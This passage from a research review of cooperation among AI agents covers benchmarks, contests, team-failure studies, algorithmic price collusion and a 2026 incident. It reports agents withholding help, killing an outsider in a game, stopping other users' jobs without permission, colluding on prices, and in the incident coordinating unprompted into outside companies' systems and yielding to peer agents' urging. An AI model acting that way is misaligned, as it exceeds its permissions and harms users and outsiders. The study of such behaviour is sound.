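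| Model | Normal | Software asks | Software answers | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
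| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It could do the work when others' help was guaranteed but did badly when it had to help them. In 39% of its private reasoning entries, it wrote about withholding information, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100 with the bonus and to 63 with the protocol.

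Yadav and colleagues conclude that small incentives suit models that fail to cooperate and protocols suit models that fail to carry out the work. Their results fit this conclusion only loosely. GPT-5-mini failed in the same way as o3 but gained more from the protocol. The protocol helped seven of the eight models more than the bonus did, possibly because it also included an instruction to answer requests and so addressed both kinds of failure.

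The test of willingness doesn't fully isolate willingness either. When software made the requests, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%, although the model normally answered 95% of requests and rarely wrote about withholding anything. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle.

Clear instructions worked better for most models in this experiment, whereas enforceable payments worked best on average in CoopEval. This makes sense because agents here lost nothing by following the protocol. A pair working on shared code in CooperBench also has no reason to withhold help, so telling the agents exactly what to share may help them more than increasing their pay.

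### The missing three-way comparison

No published experiment appears to test changed rewards, communication and social learning as separate conditions with the same agents in the same game. Tewolde and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first comparative study of cooperation mechanisms. They left out cheap talk because it can't stop defection from being the dominant strategy.

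Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, come closest to comparing the mechanisms directly. They formed groups from four language models by different developers. In a four-player Stag Hunt, letting each agent send one word before choosing raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. They then ran a ten-round public goods game in which agents could pay to punish one another, and varied both the messages and the growth factor of the common pot.

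| Growth factor | Contributions, no messages | Contributions, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% |

With four players and a multiplication factor of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner, so contributing is a loss. Raising the factor to 4 returns the whole token. The higher factor alone raised cooperation by 7 percentage points and messages alone raised it by 23, but together they raised it by 52. Agents had little reason to break their word once contributing was no longer a loss.

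At the lower factor, messages raised contributions but reduced the average payoff by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this drop to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. At the higher factor, the average payoff rose by 5%, which is oddly little for such a large increase in contributions, so the contribution rates are probably more reliable than the payoffs.

In a separate test, some groups first played a series of simpler games. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote strategic lessons from the records of those games, and the agents read these lessons before the public goods game. Groups that played the full series earned an average of 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for groups that played only the final game. Groups that played the same series but read bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1, so the content of the lessons was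 what lowered earnings. The series began with very short prisoner's dilemmas, which taught the agents to expect defection, and they kept that expectation in a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more.

These lessons resemble social learning because they passed on findings from earlier play, but the agents didn't observe or copy a more successful peer. The researchers also never combined the lessons with messages or the higher growth factor. Groups with neither lessons nor messages earned 211.7 tokens in one experiment and 184.4 in the other, apparently under the same rules, so small differences between the two experiments mean little.

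*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) combines related mechanisms in one shared-resource game. Its LLM agents copy the strategies of higher earners, punish one another, and propose and vote on norms. Cooperation can evolve under this combination with several different models, but this does not show how much cooperation each mechanism would produce alone.

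A full comparison could use Cleanup, where agents may lack an incentive to clean, information about who is at the river, and the skill to clean. Researchers could independently switch on or off a reward for cleaning, a message channel, and the chance to watch a skilled cleaner, giving eight conditions. All eight would need the same learning algorithm and amount of training. Testing the combinations matters because Madmoun and Lahlou's results suggest that a message channel may achieve little alone but be very effective once the incentives are right.

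## New partners, working teams and harm to outsiders

Researchers usually test agents with the partners they trained with, on the task they trained for, and count only the group's own rewards. Agents that pass these tests may still fail to cooperate with new partners or on real work. When they do cooperate, they may harm people outside the group.

### Private conventions

Agents often score much lower in cross-play, where researchers pair agents from separate training runs, than in self-play, where each agent plays with the partners it trained with. This happens even when all the agents share a goal and learned by the same method.

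The two-state signalling game shows why agents that communicate perfectly with their training partners can fail with new ones. About half of all successful pairs will settle on each of the game's two perfect protocols, so a sender and a listener from different pairs succeed only half the time on average, no better than babbling. With ten states and ten messages, a sender and a listener from different pairs, each with a perfect code, would agree on only one state in ten on average.

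Much of the research uses Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that train together can learn, for example, that a hint about blue cards means "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such conventions "arbitrary handshakes". In a tiny version of the game, *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) found that 30 separate training runs split between two conventions, and that agents with different conventions failed when paired.

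One remedy is to look for behaviour that agents could arrive at independently. Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together can settle on any of the nine, but two agents that trained separately and each chose one of the nine would match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time. The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) leads agents to such choices by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of a game during training, such as the colours in Hanabi, so that conventions that depend on a particular label stop working.

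Some private conventions survive the relabelling. For example, agents can still agree that a colour hint, whatever the colour, stands for a particular move. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with bots that imitate human players. Agents trained with the same algorithm still share some habits, so cross-play is an easier test than playing with a stranger, as the lower score with the bots illustrates. Off-belief learning instead trains agents to read a partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only what it literally states. This made the gap between self-play and cross-play much smaller.

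Human players solve the problem by writing down their conventions, which language models can also read. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents write Hanabi programs that follow a published set of conventions, and each program's score comes from playing with independently written programs.

### Strangers who may defect

In a mixed-motive game, a stranger may also exploit an agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger get the same score in self-play, but a permanent defector can exploit the first in every round and the second only once.

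Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, checks for such differences. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 games for two to sixteen players and over 80 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a game the agents can train in with bots they first meet during the test. In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few bots arrive. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and have to fit in with the bots' habits. In the game Cleanup, for instance, one bot cleans only while others are cleaning.

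The researchers trained agents with three algorithms, using either individual rewards or a shared reward. Overall, the agents with a shared reward did worse with strangers. In Stag Hunt, two of the algorithms reached similar training scores with either kind of reward, but the shared-reward agents scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so they hadn't learned to deal with defectors. In Cleanup, by contrast, only agents with a shared reward did significantly better than random play. Neither always acting selfishly nor always acting generously works in all the games.

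The scores count only the tested agents' rewards, which can encourage teams to build agents that distinguish teammates from strangers. In a 2023 contest described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), 23 teams submitted agents for four of the games, and the organisers tested these agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winner used hand-written rules instead of learning, and its rules could make this distinction.

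High-scoring teams often left the strangers with little reward. In one recorded game about dividing up territory, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and shared the land. This scored as successful cooperation because the contest's measure excluded the victim's loss. Trivedi and colleagues recommend adding other measures of welfare. The top two teams also ranked highest because of strong results in a few games and did very badly in others, so a high average was weak evidence of a general ability to cooperate.

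### Language models in unfamiliar company

A successor contest in 2024 tested LLM agents in Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe their actions in words and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. The scenarios came from five settings:

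- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends with different tastes choose a pub.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike.
- Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with discussion between rounds.

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it. The average score in the held-out scenarios was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent.

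Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it needed. The agents did worst where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, discourage antisocial behaviour or coordinate. For each of these labels, the average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings that carried it. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill needed in the strike and the reality show.

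The six leading agents then played one another. The agent that had been first fell to last by Elo rating, which ranks players by wins and losses, and the one that had been fourth came first. Only 24 points had originally separated the two, which on the usual Elo scale gives the stronger player a 53% chance of winning, so part of the reversal may be chance. Three other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth instead of last, but all three also ranked the new winner first.

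Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest also used a single small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

People have coped better than older language models with a partner that won't cooperate. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in Melting Pot's version of Harvest, together with a bot that kept overharvesting. The researchers also occasionally removed apples at random. The human groups preserved more apples and trees, whether or not they could talk. Without messages, the GPT-4 groups did much worse as these shocks grew more severe. Messages helped them considerably but didn't bring them up to the human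 level, apparently because the agents tended to eat the last apple on a tree.

### When nobody checks the whole

Agents on a team can still neglect part of a goal they all share. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000, when treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

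No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed for the safety goal would cost $1,445 per patient on average. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose a compromise, and the researchers measured how the team's choice differed from the single agent's.

Each team had one manager, which divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have wider gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points,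 while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A single agent that builds a whole program will usually test it, but a coder responsible for one part may not. If each of eight coders has a 5% chance of testing the whole program, the chance that any of them does is only 34%. An agent that finds a fault must then decide to fix it, even though it may be in another agent's part.

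To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. They then changed the team in various ways. The table shows how many more cases the changed teams' programs caught than an unmodified team's, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain the three recorded behaviours account for.

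| Change | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The last column comes from comparing runs in which the agents behaved alike. In these runs, the single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. This is a statistical association, and some other difference between the runs could contribute to it.

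The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification hardly affected how often anyone tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own part. Teams reliably returned to the single agent's level only when they had both a safety lead and a specification.

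The group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but its average gain was not statistically clear. Review was no more reliable, whether by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager, and with or without instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, as one would expect if responsibility works only when it is assigned to a particular agent.

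The lead and specification also worked best in the recommender task, although an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation there, since the recorded behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models were from Anthropic. The researchers also used the single agent's compromise between cost and missed cases as the target, which assumes that this compromise was the right one.

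### One agent for each user

Agents on different users' behalf don't even have a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. Their 77 scenarios covered four situations:

- Researchers share a budget for computing jobs.
- Programmers need their changes merged before a deadline.
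- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends place a group order or make a joint booking.

The table shows the results for two Claude models. The first two rows give percentages of the best achievable result, and the third gives the percentage of successful bookings. The agents in the teams could message one another.

| Situation | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
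|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between situations. In the computing scenarios, fewer agents took part as the teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also failed to put the most valuable work first. When the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

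At the clinic, the main problem was that agents didn't act on the facts they had. When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Three instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator apparently worked without those instructions.

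For four of the five models, clinic teams that could not message one another did as well as or better than teams that could. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages in the same scenarios. All the clinic agents could read shared patient notes, so they had another way to pass on information. In the computing scenarios, which had no such notes, Opus 5 teams without messages reached only 7% of the best result.

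In group orders, agents often acted before reading their messages. Users' agents had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without any change. Putting one agent in charge of ordering achieved only 47.4%, so a lead made little difference when the problem was unread messages, although it did help where nobody was setting priorities.

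A high total can also hide harm to individual users. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it.

### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

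People outside the group can lose even when every member gains. Suppose two sellers play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. If both move from low to high, their collective return (their combined profit) doubles from 2 to 4. If their customers lose 3 as a result, society is worse off by 1.

Anything that sustains cooperation between competitors in this game also sustains high prices. Competitors could cooperate openly through contracts and side payments, but most countries prohibit such agreements. If they compete repeatedly, they can keep prices high without an agreement, because each can threaten to answer a price cut with one of its own. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes can retaliate almost at once.

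The economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that Q-learners can discover this by themselves. Two simulated sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the previous round. They exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude. The researchers measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the level of a monopoly:

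Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ was between 70% and 90% across most learning settings. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix, a Δ of 85% would mean a payoff of 1.85 for each player. With the same learning settings, Δ fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

Prices might have been high only because the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. To check, the economists forced one seller to lower its price for a single round. The other seller then cut its price too, and both returned to the old price over several rounds. The first cut nearly always lowered the profits of the seller that made it, so the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

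Sceptics point out that this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market. The result also depends on the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices ended up much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. That fits Geng and colleagues' finding that learners can appear cooperative because they explore too little.

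Language models don't need such long training. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer instructed GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit by setting prices in a similar simulated market. Pairs of agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans. A company could therefore get high prices from an ordinary-looking prompt without anyone intending to collude.

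The best-known evidence from a real market concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and only after about a year. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The pattern suggests that the programs gradually learned to avoid competing, though the economists couldn't observe the programs directly.

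The American lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concern a different practice. The US government accused the company of using competing landlords' private data to set rents, which doesn't require programs to learn to collude by themselves.

### Giving up one's own task

In July 2026, AI agents working on separate cybersecurity tests began to coordinate without being told to, and their activity reached the systems of outside companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that some agents had given up their own task to help the others. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes one that at first doubted whether it should give up its remaining running time for an experiment, but agreed after other agents repeatedly urged it to.

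Training on a group reward could produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving its own task, but by giving it up can raise the chances of four others by 10 percentage points each. If each agent receives a reward of 1 for its own success, helping lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2. If all five receive the group's total instead, helping raises the agent's expected reward by 0.2, because the others gain 0.4 and it loses 0.2. Training then reinforces the sacrifice, and the agent may repeat it later in a test that scores every agent separately. OpenAI, which developed the agents, has said that it trains models to work together on the same task and suspects that this led to some unplanned collaboration. That would also fit the message-board experiments, in which two OpenAI models answered a fictitious agent's request for data. But agents can be trained together without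 a shared reward.

The agents may instead have been following their peers' instructions. Developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable, so a model may treat a message from another agent much like a user's request. i24NEWS attributes this suggestion to Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, who also mentions group reward and the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing as possible causes. Peers can also influence an agent without asking for anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an agent that justified continuing a harmful activity by pointing out that its peers were doing the same.

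These explanations predict different behavior. An agent that has learned to value the group's reward should make a sacrifice when it expects the group to benefit, even if nobody asks, whereas one that follows instructions should respond to pressure even when the sacrifice is useless. METR's cases seem to include both, since some agents gave way to urging while others volunteered after considering what the group would gain. The two causes can also work together, because if training rewards an agent for the success of another agent that directs it, obeying messages is a good way to earn the group's reward.

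An experiment could test whether an agent makes sacrifices to help the group or merely because its peers urge it to. In some trials, peers would urge a sacrifice that plainly helps nobody. In others, agents could discover a useful sacrifice that no peer has mentioned. Training two copies of a model, one with a shared reward and one without, would show whether the reward causes the behavior. If an agent will give up its own score for the group, lowering that score is a weak way to deter it from harming outsiders. An agent that merely obeys its peers might stop harming them if developers trained it to treat peers' messages as information instead of instructions.
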